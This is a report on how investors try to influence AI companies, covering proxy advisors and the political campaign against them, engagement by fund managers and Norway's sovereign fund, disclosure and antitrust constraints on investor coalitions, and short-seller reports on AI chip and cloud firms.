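BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States in 2024. State Street backed more of these proposals than the other two, but its support also fell. BlackRock explained that many proposals asked for too much, had little economic merit, or sought something the company already did.

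Alphabet's results give some indication of how the three managers voted on AI. Together they hold about a fifth of the one-vote shares, or more than a billion votes. The request for the audit committee to oversee AI won only about 456 million votes from all shareholders combined, so the managers cannot have voted most of their shares for it. The request on training data won 1,511 million votes, so one or more of them could have voted for it.

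The same managers do vote against boards when they think shareholders' rights are at stake. In 2024 and 2025, several companies asked shareholders to approve moving their legal home from Delaware to Nevada, where the law protects directors more. BlackRock supported 25% of these moves, Vanguard 17% and State Street none, according to Cooley. They are therefore much more likely to support an AI proposal about voting rights or board elections than one about harm to the public.

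### The campaign against proxy advisors

Republican officials began pressing the advisors well before 2025. *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (Gerking, Folio and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the House Judiciary Committee accused ISS and Glass Lewis in August 2023 of colluding with investors to make companies cut emissions. A group of 23 state attorneys general sent a similar letter that November. A year later, Texas and other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that the managers had used their votes to reduce coal production.

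In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 2337, which requires a proxy advisor whose recommendation takes account of "nonfinancial" factors, such as social or environmental goals, to tell its clients and the company that the advice does not serve shareholders' financial interests alone. Both advisors sued, arguing that the law punished them for their opinions. Glass Lewis (2025) also argued in its complaint that the law conflicts with federal pension rules, which require fiduciaries to consider all relevant facts, and interferes with commerce between states.

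On August 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing it against the two firms. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025) notes that the order does not protect other advisors. The Climate Litigation Database's *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton* records that Texas dropped its appeal in November and that the judge denied the state's request in May 2026 to clarify the order.

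The law has affected smaller advisors. As You Sow, which files AI proposals and publishes voting guidelines for other investors, told subscribers in 2025 that its guidelines would temporarily match management's recommendations on every item at Texas companies. These companies include SpaceX, so while the policy lasts, investors who follow the guidelines would vote against any proposal about xAI that the board opposes.

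The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, opened an investigation of Glass Lewis and ISS in late 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Proxy Advisers Glass Lewis, ISS Probed by US Antitrust Regulator* (2025). On December 11, President Trump signed the executive order *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. In it, he accuses the firms of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" when "investor returns should be the only priority."

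The order directs the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisors and shareholder proposals, and to consider requiring advisors to register and disclose more about their methods. It gives similar instructions to the FTC and the Labor Department, which oversees private pension plans, but prohibits nothing by itself. The SEC must also analyze when managers who coordinate their votes through an advisor form a "group" under the disclosure rules. This instruction could affect fund managers more than advisors. If following the same recommendation were enough to form a group, managers who together hold more than 5% of a company's shares might have to file as a single investor, which would give them a strong reason to stop following the recommendation.

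Officials then took further steps in 2026:

- **January:** In his speech, Daly also questioned whether a manager who routinely follows an advisor's standard recommendations meets its duty to clients, Zepralka and colleagues report.
- **April:** Representative Bryan Steil introduced a bill that would require advisors to register and would restrict automatic voting on their recommendations, according to Congress.wiki (2026).
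- **May to July:** Texas sued ISS and then Glass Lewis under its consumer protection law. Intelligize's *Return to Sender* describes the claim that Glass Lewis sold its advice as objective while considering social and environmental factors.
- **June:** A federal judge blocked a Kansas law on proxy advice, as Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination* reported. The advisors also won an order against a law in Indiana.
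- **August:** The Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it did not intend to challenge ISS's business on antitrust grounds.
- **September:** The SEC asked a court to make ISS hand over data on its recommendations and its clients' votes.
- **November:** Missouri sued ISS for allegedly steering investors toward social and environmental goals, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it’s secretly pushing ESG agenda*.

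The SEC's court case against ISS could affect investors most directly, because it concerns how individual clients voted. SEC (2026) says that ISS refused for more than four months to give the agency's examiners all the records they wanted. It adds that the agency has not concluded that anyone broke the law. According to ESG Today's *SEC Sues Proxy Advisor ISS for Client, Recommendation and Voting Data* (2026), ISS objected that the data would expose its clients to retaliation for their votes. The SEC replied that it may check whether political aims shape the firm's advice in ways that harm ISS's clients. At a hearing in late October, the judge seemed reluctant to block the SEC's subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

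### The critics' case and the advisors' reply

Critics object that ISS and Glass Lewis, which together have more than 90% of the proxy advice market, have too much power over US companies. The National Association of Manufacturers, which represents companies subject to the firms' recommendations, estimates that they influence nearly 40% of the US shareholder vote. That figure looks too high for 2026. Support for social proposals was 24 points higher when ISS backed them than when it opposed them. Because the two firms often agree, the gap should be far larger if they moved 40% of the vote.

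The complaint about foreign ownership is the weakest. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns most of ISS, and Canadian investors own Glass Lewis. The executive order mentions foreign ownership in its title and first paragraph but gives no example of an owner influencing a recommendation.

The complaint about conflicts of interest is more serious. ISS advises investors how to vote at companies, and another part of its business sells consulting to companies. A board that expects a difficult vote might buy the consulting in the hope of better treatment, even though ISS keeps the two businesses separate. According to Gerking and colleagues, the Justice Department withdrew its letter partly because ISS had said in 1987 that it would advise only on voting and governance. The department also stressed that voting on an advisor's recommendation does not by itself raise a competition concern.

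A conflict of this kind should make ISS too friendly to management, but critics of its politics say it is too hostile. Their complaint was more convincing in 2021, when ISS supported about two thirds of environmental and social proposals, than in 2026, when it supported 13%. Both AI proposals that ISS backed at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, and ISS opposed several from the left.

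The advisors answer that their clients choose their own policies and can ignore the advice. That argument is stronger for clients with their own guidelines than for the managers Daly described, who accept the default without looking at it. Glass Lewis also says its recommendations rest on decades of research into long-term shareholder value.

### How advisors and managers have changed

From 2027, Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting guidelines and move clients to policies that reflect their own investment aims, according to Mercer. Under the standard guidelines, a filer who convinced Glass Lewis's analysts could win a recommendation that reached every client using them. After the change, clients' policies may differ on whether to support a report on AI risks. Glass Lewis's policy on directors who fail to oversee AI is part of the standard guidelines, so from 2027 it will matter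 only to clients who adopt a similar one.

Some managers have stopped relying on the advisors. Ahmadi (2026) reports in *2026 Proxy Season* that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced in January that they would use internal AI voting systems instead. The advisor's recommendation is then no longer the default vote, but the software's suggestions can become the new default if staff rarely question them.

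BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have separated some of their voting and engagement work. BlackRock, for example, now has one stewardship team for its index funds and another for its actively managed funds. A manager with 8% of a company may therefore no longer vote all of its shares the same way. The three also let some clients choose a voting policy for the shares they own through a fund. The options have included policies written by ISS and Glass Lewis. If a client doesn't choose, the manager normally decides how to vote.

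The largest managers have become more cautious in private as well. In February 2025, SEC staff suggested that an investor who presses a company too hard might have to file the longer Schedule 13D instead of the short form for passive holders. Zepralka and colleagues say many index managers changed how they talk to companies as a result. Ahmadi describes meetings where investors now listen more and recommend less, which makes their votes harder for a board to predict.

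Companies have also begun to organize their individual shareholders. ExxonMobil lets individuals give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board, which they can cancel or override at any time. Ahmadi reports that about three quarters of the shares held by individuals went unvoted at its 2025 meeting. A year later, with the program in place and turnout higher, a request for an independent board chair won 15.2% of the vote, its lowest result in the 16 years it had been on the ballot. Westcott thinks other companies may copy the program, and it would suit a newly listed AI developer that sold many of its shares to individuals.

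### Effects on safety proposals and cost-cutting campaigns

The official actions of 2025 and 2026 came too late to explain most of the fall in support for social proposals. BlackRock and ISS had cut back their support by mid-2025, before the Texas law took effect and the executive order was issued. Average support for environmental and social proposals then leveled off at about 10% in 2026, according to Westcott, and ISS backed slightly more of them than in 2025. Earlier political pressure, such as the congressional letters of 2023, and investors' doubts about the proposals themselves may both have contributed to the fall.

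From 2027 the backlash is likely to hurt AI safety proposals more than cost-cutting campaigns. The new state laws would make it costly for an advisor to oppose management without a financial analysis, with penalties of $5,000 per violation in Indiana, according to Mondaq. Activist funds routinely supply this analysis because their campaigns rest on a forecast of higher profits. Someone asking for a report on severe AI risks would struggle to put a figure on the benefit, especially if most of it goes to people who own no shares.

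Hedge funds also need proxy advisors less, since they usually settle before a vote. In 2026 Starboard won four of the ten board seats at TripAdvisor, which it had urged to adopt AI faster to cut costs. Irenic Capital Management made a similar demand at Snap, and the company announced in April that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff. If a campaign does go to a vote, less predictable fund managers make the result riskier for both the hedge fund and the board, which may encourage settlements.

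Safety proposals can adapt by focusing on costs to the company. The proposal on training data did this by covering risks to "operations and finances" as well as public welfare, and it won ISS's support and about a third of the outside vote. A filer could write a similar proposal about the lawsuits or lost contracts that might follow an AI agent's failure. Loss of control over a future system would be harder to present this way, because there are no past losses to cite.

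## Private and joint engagement by long-term investors

Engagement means talks between investors and a company about its conduct, mostly in private. Index funds and pension funds rely on it because they expect to hold the shares for decades. Unlike shareholder proposals, these talks have no filing deadline or 500-word limit. But the company can decline to meet, or make no changes after meeting.

### From a published expectation to a sale

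An investor usually begins by publishing what it expects of all companies in a sector. Legal & General, one of Britain's largest asset managers, did this for AI in 2023. It asked technology companies for a board member accountable for AI oversight, along with risk management and openness about how they use AI. Legal & General's *Governance* reports that the firm discussed these points with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 2024, but mentions no change at any of them.

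In meetings, the investor's staff ask about gaps between the company's practice and what the investor expects. US disclosure rules limit what they can learn. A company generally may not give selected investors important unpublished information unless they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who agree usually cannot trade the company's shares until the information becomes public. An investor who asks whether an unreleased model failed a safety test will therefore probably hear only what the company has already published.

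If the talks stall, the investor can set a deadline, often the next annual meeting, and then escalate.

| Step | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Other shareholders and the press learn of the dispute | The company may end the talks |
| Vote against a director | The director risks losing support | Founders with a majority can re-elect the director |
| Shareholder proposal | All shareholders can vote on the request | The result rarely binds the board, and the SEC may abolish the rule |
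| Sale of the shares | The investor no longer profits from the conduct | The buyer may not care about the issue |

Legal & General has used votes this way on other subjects. Its asset management arm, LGIM, usually holds the board chair accountable when a company misses minimum environmental or social expectations, according to its *Global corporate governance and responsible investment principles*. After talks about deforestation in 2024, LGIM identified 119 companies it would vote against where possible, according to MHPA's *Engagement policy implementation statement*. A company can check whether it is on such a list and what it must do to get off, which makes this approach much harder to satisfy only on paper than a general request for good AI governance.

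### Why an owner of the whole market might want caution

An investor who owns part of every listed company bears some of the damage that one company does to the others. Suppose an AI developer can earn an extra $5 billion by skipping a safeguard, but doing so creates a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $10 billion. Someone who owns only the developer may still gain, because most of the damage falls on others. Whether an investor with 1.5% of every listed company gains depends on how much of the damage falls on listed companies, including the developer.

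| Share of damage borne by listed companies | Their expected loss | Expected effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 billion | Loses $45 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | Breaks even |
| 30% | $3 billion | Gains $30 million |

In general, the owner benefits from the safeguard if *psH* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of an accident, *H* its total cost, *s* the share of that cost that falls on listed companies, and *G* the developer's gain from skipping the safeguard. Harm to people who own no shares doesn't count unless it reaches a company through lawsuits, lost customers or a weaker economy. The owner therefore has more reason to fear a failure that shuts down banks than one that mainly violates the privacy of poor people.

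The same owner also profits from the AI boom. It holds shares in the developers and in the companies that sell them chips, electricity and computing capacity, so a slower industry would reduce the value of many of its holdings at once. This is a strong objection to requests to slow AI development in general, but a weaker one to a request for more testing, which may cost the industry little and prevent a very large loss. In its voting policy, Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, mentions the harm AI can do to people outside the company. Many other investors consider only the risk to the company.

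### What Norway's sovereign fund expects

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign fund, which invests the state's oil and gas income. In 2024 the fund held about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, in almost 9,000 companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). Norges Bank Investment Management had issued its guidance on AI in August 2023.

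Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, set out the fund's position with its governance team. Nicolai Tangen is the manager's chief executive and Carine Smith Ihenacho its chief governance and compliance officer. They expect companies to:

- give the board responsibility for AI, with enough expertise for the risks the company takes
- explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and give auditors or regulators enough information to verify them
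- assess what would happen if a system failed, and add controls where the risk to people or society is especially severe
- arrange independent checks and regular audits of AI systems and risk management.

They also argue that a diversified investor will benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI, and they encourage developers to work openly with regulators. The request for independent checks goes further than most AI proposals, which ask the company to report on itself. But the document sets no deadline and doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how the fund will vote if a company falls short. A year after the guidance appeared, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that boards still had a lot to learn.

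The fund publishes its votes before each meeting, which matters because a holding of 1 or 2% is too small for vote totals to reveal its position. A good test of whether it applies its own expectations when a company resists would be its votes on SHARE's request for formal board oversight of AI at Alphabet and on the requests about training data at Alphabet and Meta.

### Why Norway suspended its exclusion rules

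Until November 2025, the fund's ethical rules made the threat of a sale credible in its talks with companies. An independent Council on Ethics could recommend excluding a company, and Norges Bank decided whether to do so. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel used in the Palestinian territories. The council planned to examine large technology companies next.

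Parliament then suspended the council's power to recommend exclusions. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said one reason was to avoid a forced sale of shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). He also said that the United States had publicly raised concerns about the Caterpillar sale. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) put the value of the technology shares at risk at up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that Stoltenberg also argued it is harder to separate military suppliers from other companies now that AI and data analysis serve both armies and civilians.

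*The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that a large enough company is now safe from divestment whatever it does. The size of the holdings clearly mattered, but the dispute was about military customers, so it does not show that the fund would tolerate poor safety testing at an AI developer.

Under the interim rules, the council passes what it learns about companies to Norges Bank but no longer recommends exclusion, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. In October 2026 a government committee proposed a permanent framework that would give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would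 also allow economic considerations to outweigh ethical ones. If the government accepts this, a threat to sell will be least believable at the companies where the fund has invested most, which include the largest AI developers.

The fund still sells some shares because of companies' conduct. Since 2025 it has used language models to screen every company that enters its portfolio for signs of forced labor, corruption or fraud. RTÉ quotes the manager as saying it repeatedly sold shares in flagged companies before the rest of the market reacted. A quiet early sale protects the fund from a loss but puts no pressure on the company, which may never learn why the fund sold.

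### The investor coalition on ethical AI

An investor with 1% of a company can get more attention by approaching it with other investors. The largest organized effort of this kind on AI is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, started it in 2022. *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2025) describes the results.

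| | First phase, from September 2022 | Second phase, to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 32 | 64 |
| Assets they manage | $6.9 trillion | $11.3 trillion |
| Companies approached | 44 | 76 |
| Main request | Publish AI principles | Show how the company applies them |

The $11.3 trillion includes bonds, property and shares in companies the coalition never approached, so it is a poor measure of the investors' votes at any AI developer. Most members are European. The membership includes Amundi, Fidelity International and Schroders, but not BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, Legal & General or Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Members SHARE, Vancity and Mercy Investment Services have also filed AI proposals.

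Of the 76 companies, 52 responded and 31 agreed to a meeting. Many investors first had to deal with the company's investor relations staff, who could put them in touch with the people responsible for AI or keep them away. The largest US developers were the least willing to talk:

| Company | Response to the coalition |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Detailed talks, including access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer |
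| Alphabet | Little more than an acknowledgment |
| Amazon | Little more than an acknowledgment |
| Meta | None recorded |

The coalition counts Alphabet and Amazon among the 52 companies that responded, so that figure overstates how many really engaged. Alibaba and Tencent were more responsive than most of the US companies.

Of the first 44 companies approached, 19 published their first AI principles within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that investors had prompted or accelerated the decision. But the practice was already spreading. Among 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance had followed since 2020, the number with principles rose from 15 in its 2021 assessment to 30 by early 2023. Most of that period had passed before the coalition contacted any companies. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation,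 gave companies further reasons to publish.

A comparison with similar companies that the investors did not approach would help separate these causes. If 30% of those companies had also published principles, the coalition could take credit for the difference between 30% and 43%, or about six of the 19 companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance has much of the data needed because it assesses 200 technology companies, but it reports only a correlation.

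Between 2023 and 2024, the number of assessed companies with a committee or similar body for ethical AI rose from 19 to 41, but the share of companies' AI principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%. According to Sustainable Investor, a later assessment found that companies still disclosed little about how their AI affects human rights.

Microsoft provides the best example of a more substantial result. After shareholders raised concerns about its sales to government agencies, it hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the effects on human rights and published the findings. The shareholders' role in this disclosure is on record. However, Microsoft's 2026 review found that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on the company's cloud, so the earlier assessment evidently did not ensure that Microsoft would prevent such use.

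### When pressure costs an investor its passive status

US securities law makes the usual escalation from a request to a threat risky for the largest index managers. A manager that holds more than 5% of a company and loses its passive status must switch from Schedule 13G to Schedule 13D, and then report important changes within two business days instead of 45 days after the end of the quarter. This faster reporting is expensive for a manager with large stakes in thousands of companies.

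The SEC (2017) maintains a list of staff answers about these forms. One from February 11, 2025 distinguishes discussing a subject from putting pressure on management, and three from September 2, 2026 reassure investors about ordinary conversations. Applied to AI, they suggest the following:

| What a holder of more than 5% does | Likely effect on its Schedule 13G status |
|---|---|
| Explains its views on AI testing and how they may affect its votes | Keeps it |
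| Explains a past vote because the company asked | Keeps it |
| Says it will oppose a director unless the company adopts a specific AI policy | May lose it |
| Calls on management to accept a rival's board candidates | Loses it |

A deadline is effective when the manager tells the company in advance which change would win its support, but doing so is risky. A manager may still vote against the chair of a board that neglects AI risks, but it may have to do so without giving that warning. The company then has less reason to act before the meeting and less information about what to fix.

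Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) correctly predicted that large investors would become more cautious. Almazora's *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (2026) reports that BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings. The rule does not directly affect most members of the AI coalition, whose stakes in the big developers are far below 5%. But the coalition's members still have to avoid deciding together how to vote, because that could make them count as one holder.

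In an October 2026 report, the SEC applied similar reasoning to Climate Action 100+, an investor alliance that supported Engine No. 1's campaign at ExxonMobil. The SEC brought no charges but warned that membership in an organization whose stated purpose is to influence control of a particular company, for example by promoting dissident directors, could help disqualify an investor from using Schedule 13G. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a broader campaign against investor activism on climate risks. An AI coalition is safer asking dozens of companies for information than trying to replace a developer's board.

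SEC guidance now lets firms with passive strategies, such as index managers, abstain from voting or pass the decision on (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). If a large index manager did either, AI developers would have less reason to fear its disapproval.

### Antitrust claims against investor alliances

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on limiting output or raising prices. Texas and the other states that sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024 argue that investors with large stakes in several coal companies can produce the same result by pressing all of them to mine less, which makes coal scarcer and electricity more expensive. Quinson (2024) reports that the managers deny the claim. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, which means only that the allegations could amount to a violation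 if the states prove them.

In its June 2024 report *Climate Control*, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee made the broader accusation that Climate Action 100+ had colluded to force companies to cut emissions. The report also singles out Arjuna, which had brought the AI misinformation proposal to a vote at Microsoft six months earlier. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) called the antitrust theory "questionable" and argued that the investors were protecting the long-term value of their holdings. Climate Action 100+ had already lost support from two very large managers. Almazora reports that State Street left in early 2024 and that BlackRock largely stepped back at the same time, citing legal considerations.

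Investors' legal risk depends largely on what they ask for. A request that each developer publish its testing methods does not reduce anyone's output. A joint demand that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all delay their next models would look much more like the coal case, because customers could argue that it deprived them of better or cheaper products. Investors can lower the risk by making separate decisions and leaving each company free to choose its response. This also makes it harder to address competition between developers, because each may be willing to wait only if the others do.

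### What would show that engagement worked

Investors choose which meetings to describe and usually judge for themselves whether they succeeded. Companies also have a reason to flatter shareholders by crediting them with decisions already made. Even the better research relies on investors' own judgments of success. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li obtained one large manager's private records of 2,152 engagements with US companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager had recorded about 18% as successful. Share prices at the companies where it reported success rose more than expected, which suggests that the successes had some substance. The study covered environmental, social and governance requests made before investors began asking about frontier AI.

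The coalition's record makes it likely that investors sped up the publication of some AI principles. The record contains no case of a developer delaying a model, changing a test or giving up a customer because investors asked. Such cases may exist, since both sides often keep their talks confidential, but outsiders have no reason to assume that they do.

Convincing evidence that an investor changed a developer's conduct would start with records from before the change. Suppose an investor writes to a developer asking it to let outside experts test its next model before release, and lodges a dated copy of the letter with an independent body. The company's release plan at that time would have to show no existing intention to allow such tests. Board minutes from the following months would show whether directors discussed the request and what else influenced them, such as a new law or an accident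 at a competitor. The outside experts would confirm that they had enough access and time, and that the company fixed serious problems or postponed the release.

Investors could supply part of this record by publishing their requests after a year, including those that developers refused. The plans and minutes would have to come from the developers, which have little reason to disclose them unless investors ask.

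## Short sellers as a check on what AI companies disclose

Investors who talk privately with a company learn mostly what it is willing to tell them. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, look for what the company has left out. They don't need meetings or votes, so they can put pressure even on companies whose founders can defeat any shareholder proposal. But they make money only from problems that other investors care about.

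### How a short seller makes and loses money

A short seller borrows shares, usually from a large fund that charges a fee, and sells them immediately. Later the short seller buys the same number of shares, which is called covering, and returns them to the lender. The profit is *N*(*P*₀ − *P*₁) − *F*, where *N* is the number of shares, *P*₀ the selling price, *P*₁ the price at covering, and *F* the borrowing fee.

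If a fund shorts $1 million of shares (10,000 at $100) and covers after three months, borrowing them at a fee of 3% a year costs about $7,500.

| Price when the fund covers | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| $0 | $992,500 |
| $80 | $192,500 |
| $100 | –$7,500 |
| $150 | –$507,500 |
| $300 | –$2,007,500 |

The fund can gain at most the $1 million it received for the shares, but its possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising. As the price rises, the fund's broker demands more collateral and can force the fund to buy back the shares at a loss, even if the price collapses a month later. The fee for borrowing shares also rises when few are available. At 40% a year, it would take half the gain from a fall to $80.

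A put option limits this risk because its buyer can lose only what the option cost. It gives the buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. Three days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Leverage Shares by Themes' *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026) explained to investors how to use short sales, put options and the firm's own funds that rise when Anthropic's shares fall.

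Unlike most short sellers, who keep quiet about their positions, an activist short seller spends weeks or months investigating a company, shorts its shares, and then publishes a report that discloses the position. If the report persuades holders to sell, the price falls and the short seller buys back the shares, often within days. Finance economists Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian explained in 2016 that small short-selling firms give away their research to convince existing shareholders to sell. These firms have too little money to move the price themselves and cannot wait years for others to discover the problem.

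### Hindenburg and Super Micro Computer

On August 27, 2024, Hindenburg Research published a 19,000-word report on Super Micro Computer, a maker of AI servers then worth about $35 billion. The firm had spent three months interviewing former senior employees and industry experts and reviewing court, company and customs records. It alleged accounting manipulation, undisclosed dealings with related businesses, and failures to comply with sanctions and export controls. Nasdaq had already temporarily delisted Super Micro in 2018 for failing to file financial statements, and the company had settled SEC charges over its accounting in 2020.

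Super Micro's shares closed only 2.64% lower on the day of the short seller's report. They fell 19.02% the next day, when the company delayed its annual report, according to CMC Markets. The company told Fortune (2024) that it needed more time to assess some of its internal controls. Investors evidently gave much more weight to the company's announcement than to the short seller's accusations.

In October the auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, saying it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it. The shares fell by about a third on the day Super Micro disclosed the resignation. According to the company's filing, the auditor had first raised concerns about governance and internal controls in late July, a month before Hindenburg published its report, so the report didn't cause them. Hindenburg did warn the public two months before investors learned of the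 auditor's concerns.

Hindenburg was right about Super Micro's weak financial controls, but its central accusation of manipulated accounts remains unproven. A special committee of Super Micro's board announced in December 2024 that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management, though it recommended a new chief financial officer. In February 2025 the company filed its overdue accounts, approved by a new auditor, without restating earlier years. It also admitted serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

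Hindenburg's export allegations, which mainly concerned shipments to Russia, are harder to judge. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI technology to China. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, who then left its board, according to press reports cited in a letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee. The charges make Hindenburg's general suspicion about the company's compliance more plausible, but they don't confirm its specific claim, because an indictment doesn't establish guilt and the alleged diversion was to China.

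### Kerrisdale on CoreWeave and Burry on chip depreciation

Some short reports argue that a stock is overpriced without alleging hidden misconduct. In September 2025, Kerrisdale Capital argued that investors were paying far too much for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, whose shares had risen 30% in a week and stood nearly 200% above their March offering price. In its report, *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV)*, Kerrisdale called the company "the poster child of the AI infrastructure bubble."

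Kerrisdale argued that CoreWeave owned no important technology, that its largest customers were also signing contracts with its competitors, and that it earned less on its investments than its financing cost. According to Oninvest's *'Lacks uniqueness'*, Kerrisdale considered the shares twelve times overvalued. *CoreWeave shares rise despite Kerrisdale Capital short report* (2025) reported that the shares still rose that day because CoreWeave had just announced a deal that gave Nvidia access to its unsold capacity.

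By March 2026, CoreWeave's shares had fallen 40% from their late-2025 level, according to Duprey's *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (2026). Kerrisdale was right that the price was vulnerable, but a twelvefold overvaluation implies a fall of about 92%. Whether the business destroys value depends on what its data centers earn over many years.

Michael Burry, whose bet against US mortgages became the subject of the book and film *The Big Short*, accused the large cloud companies in November 2025 of understating depreciation. Depreciation is the yearly expense that spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. Spreading the cost of $90 billion of servers over six years instead of three cuts the yearly expense from $30 billion to $15 billion. This raises profit by $15 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the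 next three. A company that buys more servers every year can keep postponing the reduction in profit.

Burry estimated that the companies would inflate their profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page rebuttal that listed his social media posts first among the criticisms it answered, according to The American Bazaar. Burry replied that he stood by his analysis, according to SemiWiki. Duprey reports that CoreWeave also defended its accounting, citing five-year customer contracts and older chips that kept 95% of their value.

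The cloud companies disagreed about how long servers last. Early in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. The Dig observes that Amazon's reversal got little attention until Burry made the subject famous. His word "fraud" went too far, since the companies publish these estimates in their annual reports. The disagreement is about a forecast, and it can't be settled until it's clear how long the chips bought in the boom stay in use.

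Share prices are a poor test of Burry's claim. By March 2026, Nvidia had fallen 14% and the software company Palantir 24% since Burry disclosed bets against them, but Duprey attributes part of the declines to wider worries about AI spending. Neither company was among the cloud providers he accused. If chips did wear out in three years, Nvidia might even benefit, because its customers would have to replace them sooner.

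### Culper and Nvidia

Culper Research, a small New York firm, published the most consequential short report of 2026 on May 13. It targeted Nvidia, then the world's most valuable listed company. Huang had told investors that Nvidia's computing business in China had fallen to zero after the US trade restrictions of April 2025, according to Maher's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*. Culper believed China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through illegally diverted chips and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. The report focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer that US and Singaporean authorities were investigating.

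Nvidia had already said that its checks of data centers found no evidence of diversion. But the Senate Banking Committee cited Culper's estimate in its letter to Nvidia, alongside Huang's statement that there was no evidence of any chips being diverted.

Culper's 40-page report also described Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, a former television reporter and finance executive who is not related to him. In November, reports that she was a suspected Chinese spy helped reduce Nvidia's market value by $450 billion in two days, according to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties*. Jensen Huang resigned during the company's investigation, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. By November 12 the shares had fallen about 25% since Culper's report, by Hindustan Times' calculation in *‘Nvidia has a significant China problem’* (2026). Other chip shares were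 also falling that autumn, so Culper's allegations explain only part of the decline.

Culper identified the relationship six months before it became a crisis for the company. That makes its research look more credible, but it is not evidence that chips reached China, let alone that they brought in a fifth of computing revenue. Confirming the revenue claim would require shipping records, the identity of the final users, or the findings of the government investigations.

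A week after Huang's resignation, Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an affiliated hedge fund, made a narrower claim about AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. It alleged that since the US put the Chinese server maker IEIT on its export blacklist, IEIT had built at least six newer versions of AMD's startup software into its server updates. AMD rejected the allegations, and Hunterbrook conceded that it could not prove an export violation, according to Faisal's *AMD Shares Plunge 8%* (2026).

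AMD's shares nevertheless fell 7.7% that day, erasing about $67 billion of market value. They were down nearly another 10% during trading on Friday (International Business Times, *AMD Stock Plunges Nearly 10% as Hunterbrook Short Report on China Ties*, 2026). Hunterbrook published its report on the day Anthropic began trading, and Phillips attributes part of the first day's fall to investors selling AMD to buy Anthropic and to a general drop in the market (*AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, 2026). Any estimate of how much of the loss came from these causes and how much from Hunterbrook's report would be a guess.

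### How often short sellers are right

In a 2010 paper, Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied US companies that the SEC had penalized for misrepresenting their finances. They compared each company's short interest, the amount of its stock that short sellers have borrowed and sold, with the normal level for similar companies. Relative to that level, short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more in the most serious cases. Misconduct also tended to be discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. Short sellers had apparently recognized many of the problems from the outside, and their selling kept prices from rising as far above the companies' real value as they otherwise would have.

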